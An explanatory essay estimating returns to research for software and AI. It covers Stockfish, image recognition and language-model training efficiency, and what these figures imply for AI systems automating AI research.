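Bloom and colleagues see this work as complementary to theirs. It gives one reason beta would be above zero, since people have more to learn as the stock of knowledge grows. But the obstacle is the time people need to learn, and discoveries themselves need not have become scarcer.

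### If the researchers were copies of an AI system

These economists were writing about human researchers, so applying their explanations to a workforce of copies of one AI system is an inference. If useful discoveries are simply running out, the copies would help only by adding more researchers. With r at 0.25, doubling an economy's productivity takes 16 times the research effort, whether people or AI systems supply it.

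If copies of an AI system did the research, talent would not be diluted, because the millionth copy would be as able as the first. The right estimate of r would then be the one corrected for ability, perhaps 0.36 to 0.5 for the American economy. However, systems with the same training may tend to try the same things, and that duplication would lower lambda.

The burden of knowledge would probably shrink a good deal if AI systems did the research, because a developer trains a system once, every copy starts with what it learned, and no copy retires. Some of the burden could return as longer and more expensive training, and copies working on separate parts of a problem would still have to combine their results.

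If markets are the obstacle, more researchers would produce more inventions, but firms would be slow to adopt them and national productivity would rise only a little. But a laboratory that improves its own training methods can use a new method in its next model without first winning over customers or taking market share from a rival. To the extent that slow adoption explains the low American estimate, that estimate understates what such a laboratory would gain from more research.

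## A chess engine, image recognition and other software

Software research resembles the work of an AI laboratory more closely than research on corn or a whole economy does. Anyone can copy a better program at almost no cost, and anyone can measure progress by running the old and new versions on the same machine. Effort is harder to measure, because few projects have kept a continuous record of the work that went into them. Erdil and colleagues found such a record for Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers develop and test in public and that is among the strongest in the world.

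### Turning chess ratings into efficiency

The Stockfish developers rate successive versions in Elo points, the scale used in competitive chess, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent. Elo ratings do not fit the Jones equation directly, so Erdil and colleagues converted each rating gain into the increase in computing speed that would have produced the same gain.

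An engine plays better when it has longer to search. In *Useful data*, a page of measurements on the project's wiki, the developers report that running the program 1 per cent faster adds about 1.43 points when each player has a minute for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move. This agrees with the formula that Erdil and colleagues used on the advice of a major contributor to the project, in which a gain of E points multiplies efficiency by exp(E/143), so about 99 points count as a doubling. Efficiency here refers to running the program, not training it, so a version with twice the efficiency plays equally well in half the time.

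Nobody knows how many hours volunteers have spent thinking about Stockfish, so Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, averaged over the previous 30 days. Volunteers lend their computers to Fishtest to play games between the current program and a version with a proposed change. The count rises when people propose more changes and also when they have more computing power to test them. When announcing Stockfish 17.1, the developers called the reliable supply of testing resources "key for the progress of the engine". The count is a crude measure of effort because a slight change to one number and an entirely new way of judging positions each count as a test, and it leaves out research outside the project.

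Some of that outside research led to a large improvement. In August 2020 the developers added NNUE, a small neural network that judges positions. Version 12, the first release to include it, gained between 174 and 217 points over version 11, depending on the opening positions in the test games. No other step between versions 7 and 15 added more than 97 points, and this one accounted for about three-tenths of the total gain. The jump could have distorted Erdil and colleagues' estimates if they had assumed normally distributed noise. They used a family of distributions that allows rare, large upward jumps, though even then their simulated histories seldom contain one as big.

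| | Estimate | Standard error | What it means for Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta | 0.476 | 0.066 | Each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate that the same effort achieves by 28 per cent |
| lambda | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the number of tests raises the growth rate at once by 31 per cent |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | Doubling efficiency takes about 2.3 times the effort in the long run |

Beta is about seven standard errors above zero, so ideas for improving Stockfish got harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly interprets the earlier estimates for software and AI as implying that growth would slow with a fixed number of researchers. It is much less clear whether r is below 1, because the estimate is only a little more than one standard error from 1.

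The evidence that effort matters is stronger for Stockfish than for the American economy, with p = 0.004 on the same test that gave p = 0.13 for the American figures. The chess data also make it possible to separate lambda from beta, because tests per day and efficiency did not rise in step. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the equation to the first 80 per cent of the data, with and without effort, and used it to predict the rest. The remaining observations were about 16 times as probable when effort was included, which they consider a slight advantage.

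Volunteers may also run more tests when the engine looks easy to improve, in which case good prospects would cause both the effort and the gains. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that changed the number of tests without otherwise affecting progress, but found nothing with enough data. They say the resulting error could go in either direction.

### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

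The number of tests grew by 23 per cent a year and efficiency by 55 per cent. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

If a project ran the same number of tests every day for ten years, the engine would keep improving, but ever more slowly as volunteers worked through the easier ideas. Dividing that progress by the growth in effort, which is zero, would give infinite returns. This calculation attributes all progress to growth in effort, but constant effort also produces progress. The problem disappears only when growth is steady.

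Stockfish was far from steady growth. With r at 0.825 and tests growing by 23 per cent a year, efficiency would settle at 19 per cent a year, and it grew almost three times as fast. The fitted equation accounts for the difference by implying that volunteers began with a large stock of easy improvements. Suppose lambda, beta and the growth of tests take their estimated values, efficiency grows at an average of 55 per cent a year for a decade, and chance plays no part. Efficiency must then rise about 3.5-fold in the first year and only 1.36-fold in the tenth, on its way down to a steady 1.21-fold. (All the percentages are slopes on a logarithmic plot.)

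The error is larger when lambda is low. When lambda is high, the latest and largest effort outweighs all earlier effort, so efficiency soon keeps pace with it. Erdil and colleagues prove that the simple division becomes exact as lambda increases without limit, provided effort keeps rising. At Stockfish's lambda of 0.39, a tenfold increase in tests speeds up progress only 2.5-fold, and the early years still count heavily in the average.

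The same error could affect estimates for any young field in which researchers start with many easy ideas. The chip estimate of about 5 is less likely to have this error because transistor density grew at nearly the same rate for more than 40 years.

### How much speed is a rating point worth?

The standard error of 0.15 does not include uncertainty about the conversion from rating points to speed, and r is directly proportional to the number of doublings of speed assigned to each point. If that number were twice as large, each doubling of effort would have produced twice as many doublings of efficiency, and r would be about 1.65.

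The developers' measurements vary a good deal. In games of ten seconds a side, a 1 per cent speedup is worth 2.10 rating points instead of 1.43, and using the higher figure would lower r to about 0.56. But newer versions gain less from extra time. In *Useful data*, 20 per cent more time adds about 38 points to version 7 and about 25 to version 15, in very short games with one set of openings. A rating point therefore corresponds to a larger speedup than it used to, so a fixed formula undervalues recent progress.

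In one set of longer games, version 17 beat version 14 by 164 points at equal time, which the formula converts into a threefold gain in efficiency. A direct comparison suggests a larger gain. When the developers gave version 14 eight times as long, it still lost, and they estimated that it would need about 16 times as long to draw level. In short games, about six times as long was enough, so the gain also depends on how much computing the players have.

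If the formula had understated progress by this much throughout the engine's history, r would be about 2. It probably didn't, because older versions gained more points from extra time. Still, the error makes the estimate of r too low. The range for Stockfish runs from a little over a half to perhaps 2, and values near 1 are the most plausible.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2022

The chess engine Stockfish has little to do with training large neural networks. The first careful measurements of training efficiency come from image recognition, where researchers compared methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012, the ImageNet results of a network called AlexNet set off the modern interest in neural networks.

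Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained later networks until they matched AlexNet, which had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 per cent of pictures. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made chips 11 times better over the same seven years. Most of the gain came from the best network needing 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures, and each pass also took half as many operations.

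Hernandez and Brown's result depended on small choices. AlexNet came very close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping it there would have given a 30-fold gain. They also changed how the size of a network's adjustments shrinks during training, which often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. Rates also varied by task, and in machine translation, compute needs fell 61-fold in three years.

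Hernandez and Brown did not estimate returns to research, but quoted Bloom and colleagues and thought rising investment had probably been important in keeping progress going. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, measured efficiency without a fixed performance target. Starting from 124 published models, they fitted an equation that predicts a model's accuracy from its compute, number of training images and year of publication. The effect of the year shows how much more accurate a later model is with the same resources. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months.

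The two results differ partly because they use different accuracy targets. An early network can reach a modest accuracy with a little more compute, so progress towards that accuracy looks slow. It might need an enormous amount to match a recent network, so progress towards a high accuracy looks very fast. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the compute needed to label 60 per cent of pictures correctly at the first guess halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halves about every three weeks.

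Both figures describe image classifiers from a decade that ended in 2022, and laboratories have since moved most of their effort to other kinds of system. Even for that decade, the data cannot show whether ideas got harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few models from the early years to estimate a changing rate of improvement, so they assumed a constant one, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant.

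### Four fields, one growth figure each

Erdil and colleagues nonetheless used the nine-month figure to estimate r for image recognition. They also estimated r for reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and it is more efficient if it needs fewer trials. SAT solvers work out whether a long list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses.

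| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Period | Median r (90% range) | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |

Each row is based on one growth figure for efficiency and a count of the people who published papers on the subject. One growth figure cannot determine both lambda and beta, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. Their starting range for r was very wide, with a median of 1 and 90 per cent of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5. The growth figure narrowed this range considerably.

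The medians are close to the simple ratios, but this does not independently confirm the ratios, because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions under which efficiency and effort would typically both grow exponentially. A single average growth rate would not show whether one of these fields was as far from steady growth as Stockfish.

The 90 per cent ranges also leave out uncertainty in the growth figure, which is often the least certain part of the estimate. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time rather than measuring it. They based it on Moore's law and a statement by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. This makes the SAT solver estimate, the highest in the table, one of the least certain.

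The other ratios also depend heavily on which estimate of progress is used. The reinforcement-learning figure comes from a study by Dorner, which found doubling times of 5 to 18 months depending on the task and the target, according to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That range would put the simple ratio between 1 and 3.7. In image recognition, replacing the nine-month figure with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months lowers the ratio from 1.45 to about 0.8. For linear programming, Erdil and colleagues used a ninefold improvement over 20 years. The same comparison of old and new solvers found a 50-fold improvement on problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Using that figure with the same count of authors would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 2.7.

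Counting researchers narrowly or broadly can affect the estimate of r. For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues counted people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The ratio in the table implies that their number grew by almost 90 per cent a year, or nearly 600-fold in a decade. Very few people worked on that combination in 2012, and many who joined later must have come from older branches of computer vision. A count of everyone in computer vision would presumably have grown more slowly and given a higher r.

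The author counts also leave out experiment compute, which probably makes r look too high. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the largest AI training runs used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and researchers surely had far more for their experiments as well. Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues worked, summarizes the estimates in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which points out that software and hardware have improved at similar speeds. Faster machines may let researchers try more complex ideas, some of which then save compute. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a related effect, in which a method helps only on large machines. When Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, modern techniques more than halved its errors with no extra compute, but a miniature version of a newer design, the Vision Transformer, performed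 poorly at that scale.

The choice of fields probably raises the estimates further, because people mostly measure progress where there has been some. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson of 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, which found that around half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all. Researchers presumably worked on some of those families too, with little or no success.

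Epoch AI's researchers rightly put more weight on Stockfish than on the four fields, because it has much more data. They also caution that the measure differs between fields. For image recognition it is the compute used in training, and for reinforcement learning it is the number of trials. They say in the summary that none of the four medians is significantly above 1. This is true of three, but the 90 per cent range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

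*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single figure for software returns, "on the order of 1.25", which it takes from Erdil and colleagues. It allows for roughly a tenfold range of uncertainty in the parameter it derives from that figure. This range is sensible because 1.25 is a compromise between estimates for a chess engine and a few loosely measured fields, and nobody has observed returns of 1.25 in any of them.

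### Larger teams and longer reference lists

Bibliographic records offer another way to test whether ideas in AI are getting harder to find. If the burden of knowledge is growing, papers should have more authors and cite more earlier work. An informal analysis of about 5,200 papers from 12 long-standing AI journals and conferences, up to 2023, found that both had risen. Both rose faster among about 1,400 prominent AI preprints published since 2012. Earlier studies had found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

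These trends fit a growing burden of knowledge, but other causes could produce them. Students now face pressure to publish more papers, and joining one another's projects is an easy way to do it. Reference lists may have grown because there is more to cite, or because reviewers expect longer ones. The studies of mathematics and economics also looked at authors' ages when they first published, which is more direct evidence of how long people must study. The AI analysis had no such data.

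Proving that the burden has increased would not give a value for beta or r. Both require a measure of how far the technology advanced, and a paper with eight authors and 60 references may report a large advance or none. Counting papers per researcher wouldn't help. If the number of papers grew faster than the number of researchers, ideas would appear to be getting easier to find even if the papers contained no more of them.

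## Language models: how fast training gets cheaper and how fast the laboratories grow

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the leading laboratories now spend most of their research effort on them. Estimating r for language models requires the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Laboratories publish neither, so outside researchers infer both from scattered public data.

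### Efficiency as the part that compute does not explain

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and newer models do this better than older ones. Analysts estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and attribute the rest to better methods. Economists calculate total factor productivity in much the same way.

Suppose a 2022 model reaches a certain score with 100 units of compute, and a model built with 2020 methods would have needed 1,000. Methods have then become ten times as efficient in two years, which is a factor of a little over three per year. The figure of 1,000 is the weak point, because usually nobody trained such a large model with the old methods and analysts have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

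For some time the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They collected more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 that developers had tested on the same few collections of text, and about 230 had enough information to use. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size N (the number of adjustable values in the network) and the amount of training text D:

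error = a / N^p + b / D^q

They then assumed that better methods raise the effective values of N and D each year, each by its own constant percentage, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so adding the two percentages gives the yearly growth in efficiency. By this method, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, which later writers round to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months.

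The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

The equation also assumes that a year of progress reduces the compute needed by the same percentage in small and large training runs. Versions without this assumption predicted held-out results almost as well, so the researchers could not tell from their data whether the assumption is true.

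Another assumption is that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, then a researcher at MIT, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, who co-led the study, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Using updated data, he also gives a much wider 95 per cent interval for the threefold figure, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

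### Why later estimates are higher

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured performance by the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in one family differ in compute but share nearly the same methods. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. They used this relationship to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, and estimated the contribution of better methods at about 3.5-fold a year.

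Cunningham and colleagues describe this figure as covering all stages of training, while Epoch AI lists it as mostly pre-training and rounds it to 3. Both are partly right. The tests are run on finished models, so gains from post-training affect the result, but there is almost no public data on how much compute post-training uses.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same idea with a broader measure of performance, a single capability scale that combines the results of 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

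1. Within three families of Llama models, each 2.7-fold increase in compute (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) added 0.168 points of capability on average.
2. Among the most capable models of each period, the capability that compute didn't explain rose by 0.297 points a year.
3. Gaining 0.297 points through compute alone would take 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 logarithmic units, or about six times as much compute. Efficiency therefore rose about sixfold a year.

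The result depends heavily on which model family is used in the first step. The first Llama family gives a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. Together, their uncertainty ranges run from no progress to a 50-fold gain. Extra compute seems to have helped Llama 3.1 less than the older families, so the calculation attributes more of the overall improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 figure less.

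Epoch AI now estimates that training efficiency, including gains from post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is Anson Ho's personal best guess after reviewing the literature, and he warned that it might change from one day to the next. Post-training is a plausible reason why the estimate is higher than the older threefold one. For instance, Ho estimated that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, needed about a tenth of the training compute to get the same scores on some science and mathematics tests.

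The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper covers models released between 2023 and 2025 and tracks the least compute used so far to reach each of a dozen capability levels. That amount fell by a factor of 16 per year for the median level and about 60 in a weighted average of the levels.

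The estimates differ widely between capability levels. The training compute needed fell about 2-fold a year for one level and 30,000-fold for another, and both figures rest on a few models released within months of each other. Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. They also pointed out that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute to answer each question. MIRI itself expected a lower rate for the following year, 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

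Even if these figures are right, they differ from the other estimates because they measure how much cheaper it becomes to match a model that already exists. Imitators know the goal is achievable, and they can train on text written by the stronger model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its larger teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A laboratory trying to build the most capable model has no teacher to copy, so the catch-up rate is useful for predicting how quickly rivals will follow but overstates the progress research makes at the frontier.

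*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the threefold estimate with two others. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, and a study of falling prices for the use of open models found about threefold after allowing for cheaper hardware. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is a slower rate, about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2 is small by current standards, and the rate depends heavily on the size of the model.

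### Small experiments find much less progress

The threefold yearly rate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain by training small models themselves rather than analysing published results.

They took a modern design, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together with the switch from the older kind of network, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but an improvement helps less when the model already has the others. A survey of other people's results suggested that the inventions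 they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. That would put the total gain for small models below 100-fold, compared with the expected 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared network designs at several sizes. Before 2017, developers commonly built language models as long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a text one piece at a time. Since then they have mostly used the Transformer, which processes many pieces at once. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017, they estimated that the LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much.

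Most other improvements showed no such pattern. A modern Transformer beat one built to resemble the early versions by about the same factor at every size tested. The other exception was a change in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended a split that used too little text, as later work showed, and the waste grew with model size.

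For the largest models of 2023, the reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The move to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the better balance between training text and network size for a factor of 3.7. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, on which these two changes make up 88 per cent of the total.

The experiments used networks with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest commercial models have. Epoch AI points out that the figures for large models therefore extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on size might change over that range. The reconstruction also leaves out post-training and better data. It still gives good reason to doubt that a steady stream of inventions produced the historical trend.

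### How growing compute can look like research progress

Measured efficiency can rise with no new research if the value of a method depends on the size of the training run. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then had no further ideas, while training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold in a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26-fold in one 30 times larger. If the advantage kept growing with compute in that way, it would rise about 1.8-fold a year. An analyst would then record rapid progress by comparing new models with the LSTM, but none by comparing them with the 2017 Transformer.

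In the Jones equation, all growth in A comes from research effort. If some of it came from larger training runs, r overstates what additional research would achieve with training runs of a fixed size. In the example, growing compute would account for a factor of 1.8 in a threefold yearly gain, and research for the remaining factor of 1.7. With research effort tripling each year, r would be about 0.46 instead of 1. The 1.8 comes from an uncertain extrapolation, but it shows how large the error could be.

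Research still deserves some of the credit for the other part, because researchers had to invent the Transformer before larger training runs could exploit it. The invention happened once, but its measured benefit kept growing for years, so for an invention like this it makes little sense to relate each year's gain to that year's research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues regard the experiments as conclusive proof that it is wrong to model efficiency with a single figure for training runs of all sizes. But they suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to larger runs because laboratories kept making their runs larger. If training compute stopped growing, laboratories would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, and might find them. Epoch AI accepts that this is possible but suspects that such methods are hard to find, because developers already had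 reason to want them.

### Better data

Beren Millidge, a researcher quoted in both discussions, offers another explanation for the fast estimates. He argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. Early language models learned from loosely filtered web pages. Developers now filter the text more carefully and rebalance it, and they also train on material that other models wrote for the tasks they want a model to do.

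Epoch AI finds this persuasive, partly because laboratories spend so much on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data and on environments in which models learn by trial and error. Better data would also explain why models kept improving in the year to early 2026 although training compute hardly grew, which the Transformer's advantage in large runs cannot explain.

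It probably doesn't explain everything. A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, from almost six years earlier. Some of the studies that found rapid progress had tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on large amounts of machine-written text. Gundlach and colleagues found published estimates of at most a threefold gain from better data selection, and considered them too uncertain to include in their total.

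If Millidge is right, estimates of r need to include spending on data. Paying experts to write training examples is research effort in the broad sense, but counts of laboratory staff and chips leave it out. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of how much laboratories spend on data, let alone how fast the spending grows. If it has grown faster than staff and compute, the usual figures understate the growth in effort, and r is lower. On the other hand, better data might raise performance without larger training runs, so a laboratory short of training compute could perhaps still make progress. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering text for pre-training is probably a one-off gain, whereas post-training data may be easier to keep expanding.

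### Staff, chips and experiments

Cunningham and colleagues have collected the available figures on research effort. According to Epoch AI's company data, total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and Wu separately found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. These figures include salespeople, lawyers and managers, so they would overstate the growth in researchers if business staff grew faster than research staff as the companies commercialised their models.

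The total computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. This figure covers all uses of the chips, including answering customers' questions, so it is only a proxy for the compute that laboratories use for research.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The other 90 per cent went to trying out ideas and to other training whose results never reached a public product. Other researchers have estimated similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

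Experiments may need so much compute because an idea can behave differently in a large model. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Teaching a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have achieved little, although the technique later became very important. A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models could therefore reject good ones and adopt bad ones.

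### Combining people and compute into one measure

Employees and chips have no common unit, so an analyst can't simply add them together. Cunningham and colleagues define the growth of research effort as the average of the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by how much the laboratory spends on each:

growth of effort = staff share × growth of staff + experiment share × growth of experiment compute + assistant share × growth of compute for AI assistants

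The growth rates are slopes on a logarithmic plot, and the shares add up to 1. The shares serve as weights on the assumption that a laboratory divides its budget to get the most research. If the last dollar spent on chips added more to research than the last dollar spent on staff, the laboratory could get more research for the same cost by moving money from staff to chips. Once it has made all such changes, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount. In that case, if staff take 40 per cent of the budget, raising staff by 1 per cent raises research effort by 0.4 per cent.

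Laboratories may misjudge their needs, or be unable to buy chips or hire people quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even then, the shares show how useful a laboratory believes each input is.

Bloom and colleagues avoided this problem for chips by dividing research spending by graduate wages, which makes sense when researchers are the main expense. At an AI laboratory, a dollar buys more compute every year but not more of a researcher's time. Cunningham and colleagues describe dividing total spending by an index of compute prices and researchers' wages instead, but nobody has built such an index for AI research.

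The exact shares of spending on staff and compute are also unknown. Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing several leading models. If staff account for a third of spending and double each year while compute grows 3.3-fold, effort would grow about 2.8-fold a year. It would grow 3.2-fold if staff tripled instead, and 2.6-fold if staff doubled but took half the budget. The estimate is therefore not very sensitive to the uncertainty about shares and headcount.

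Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experiment compute both grow about threefold a year, so effort does too, whatever the share of each. They leave out the compute used by AI assistants because no laboratory publishes how large a share it is. This input was probably small until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort at OpenAI has therefore probably been growing faster than threefold a year recently.

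### How have people and compute worked together so far?

The weighted average shows how much effort grows when staff and compute both change by modest amounts. It doesn't show what would happen if a laboratory had plenty of one and very little of the other. Researchers have studied this case using two simple assumptions and one direct measurement.

In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only input that matters, so extra researchers add nothing. They made this assumption partly because they found it plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. Under this assumption, r is about 1.05 if each year efficiency rises 3.5-fold and experiment compute rises 3.3-fold.

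In an appendix, they let researchers contribute too, by replacing effort in the Jones equation with

effort = (experiment compute)^(1 − α) × (researchers)^α

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α at a third, doubling researchers raises effort by 26 per cent, doubling compute raises it by 59 per cent, and doubling both doubles it. This is the same as the weighted average, with α as the staff share, as long as the shares stay constant. The formula assumes that a laboratory can always make up for missing compute with enough researchers, and the other way round, though at a rising cost.

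Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how easily researchers and compute replace each other, using changes in their relative price. If they replace each other easily, a laboratory should switch strongly towards whichever has become cheaper. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive. The historical record is also hard to interpret because staff and compute have both grown quickly and at similar rates, much as productivity and research effort did in the American data.

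Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could settle the question by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and compute. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Neither method would perfectly predict progress at a laboratory with millions of AI researchers, but even the survey would be better than the present evidence.

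### Returns to research in language models

Cunningham and colleagues combine a threefold yearly gain in efficiency with a threefold yearly rise in effort. Both have a logarithmic growth rate of ln 3 per year, so r, the ratio of the two rates, is 1.

In the table below, effort always triples each year, but the estimate of efficiency growth varies. The figures for Gundlach and colleagues are the yearly rates that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to them, 1.5-fold for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

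| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the figure | r | Rise in effort needed to double efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 0.37 | 6.5-fold |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | 0.83 | 2.3-fold |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.0 | 2-fold |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | 1.1 | 1.8-fold |
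| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.6 | 1.5-fold |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.1 | 1.4-fold |

The efficiency estimates affect r far more than the effort estimates do. With efficiency tripling, r is between about 0.95 and 1.2 across the assumptions about staff and spending shares, while across the whole table it ranges from 0.37 to 2.1. Epoch AI's 80 per cent range for efficiency, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, would alone put r between 0.6 and 3.6.

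Replacing the threefold figure with tenfold should raise estimates of r about 2.1-fold, not "several-fold" as Epoch AI argues, because r is a ratio of logarithmic growth rates and log 10 is about 2.1 times log 3. Even 2.1 is probably too high, because the tenfold figure includes gains from post-training, while the effort figure leaves out the data and practice environments that laboratories have recently spent heavily on for post-training.

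Gundlach and colleagues' 1.5-fold figure is closer to what research achieves when training runs stay small, and their 2.5-fold figure includes gains that depend on growing compute. Both figures leave out most of the progress in data and post-training, so they probably understate what research has achieved. An r somewhat above 1 fits this evidence about as well as an r somewhat below 1.

All the rows are calculated assuming steady growth, which made the simple ratio very misleading for Stockfish. The assumption is less of a problem for language models because effort has grown much faster. When effort grows at a constant rate, the gap between a technology's growth rate and its steady rate halves roughly every 0.69 / (lambda × growth of effort) years. For Stockfish that is nearly eight years. With effort tripling every year, it is about eight months if lambda is 1 and 19 months if lambda is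 0.4. Whitfill and colleagues also find that their model settles into steady growth within months.

Steady growth also requires that laboratories don't suddenly find many new easy ideas, and post-training may have provided them. Anson Ho thinks progress may have sped up as laboratories turned to it. If so, part of the recent gain came from easy improvements, like those volunteers found in Stockfish's first years, and a ratio based on the recent gain would overstate the long-run returns to research.

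## What follows if researcher numbers stop growing so fast

Training efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Effort can't keep tripling for long, because laboratories would run out of people to hire, chips to buy or money to pay for both. The size of the resulting slowdown in progress would depend on which input runs short and on how much harder each advance makes the next.

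### How many triplings are left

Suppose the leading AI laboratories together employ 10,000 researchers and the world has ten million researchers in all subjects. If the laboratories tripled their research staff every year, they would have 270,000 researchers after three years and 7.3 million after six. A seventh tripling would take more researchers than the world has. These round numbers are illustrative, but an error of a factor of three in either one would move that limit by only one year.

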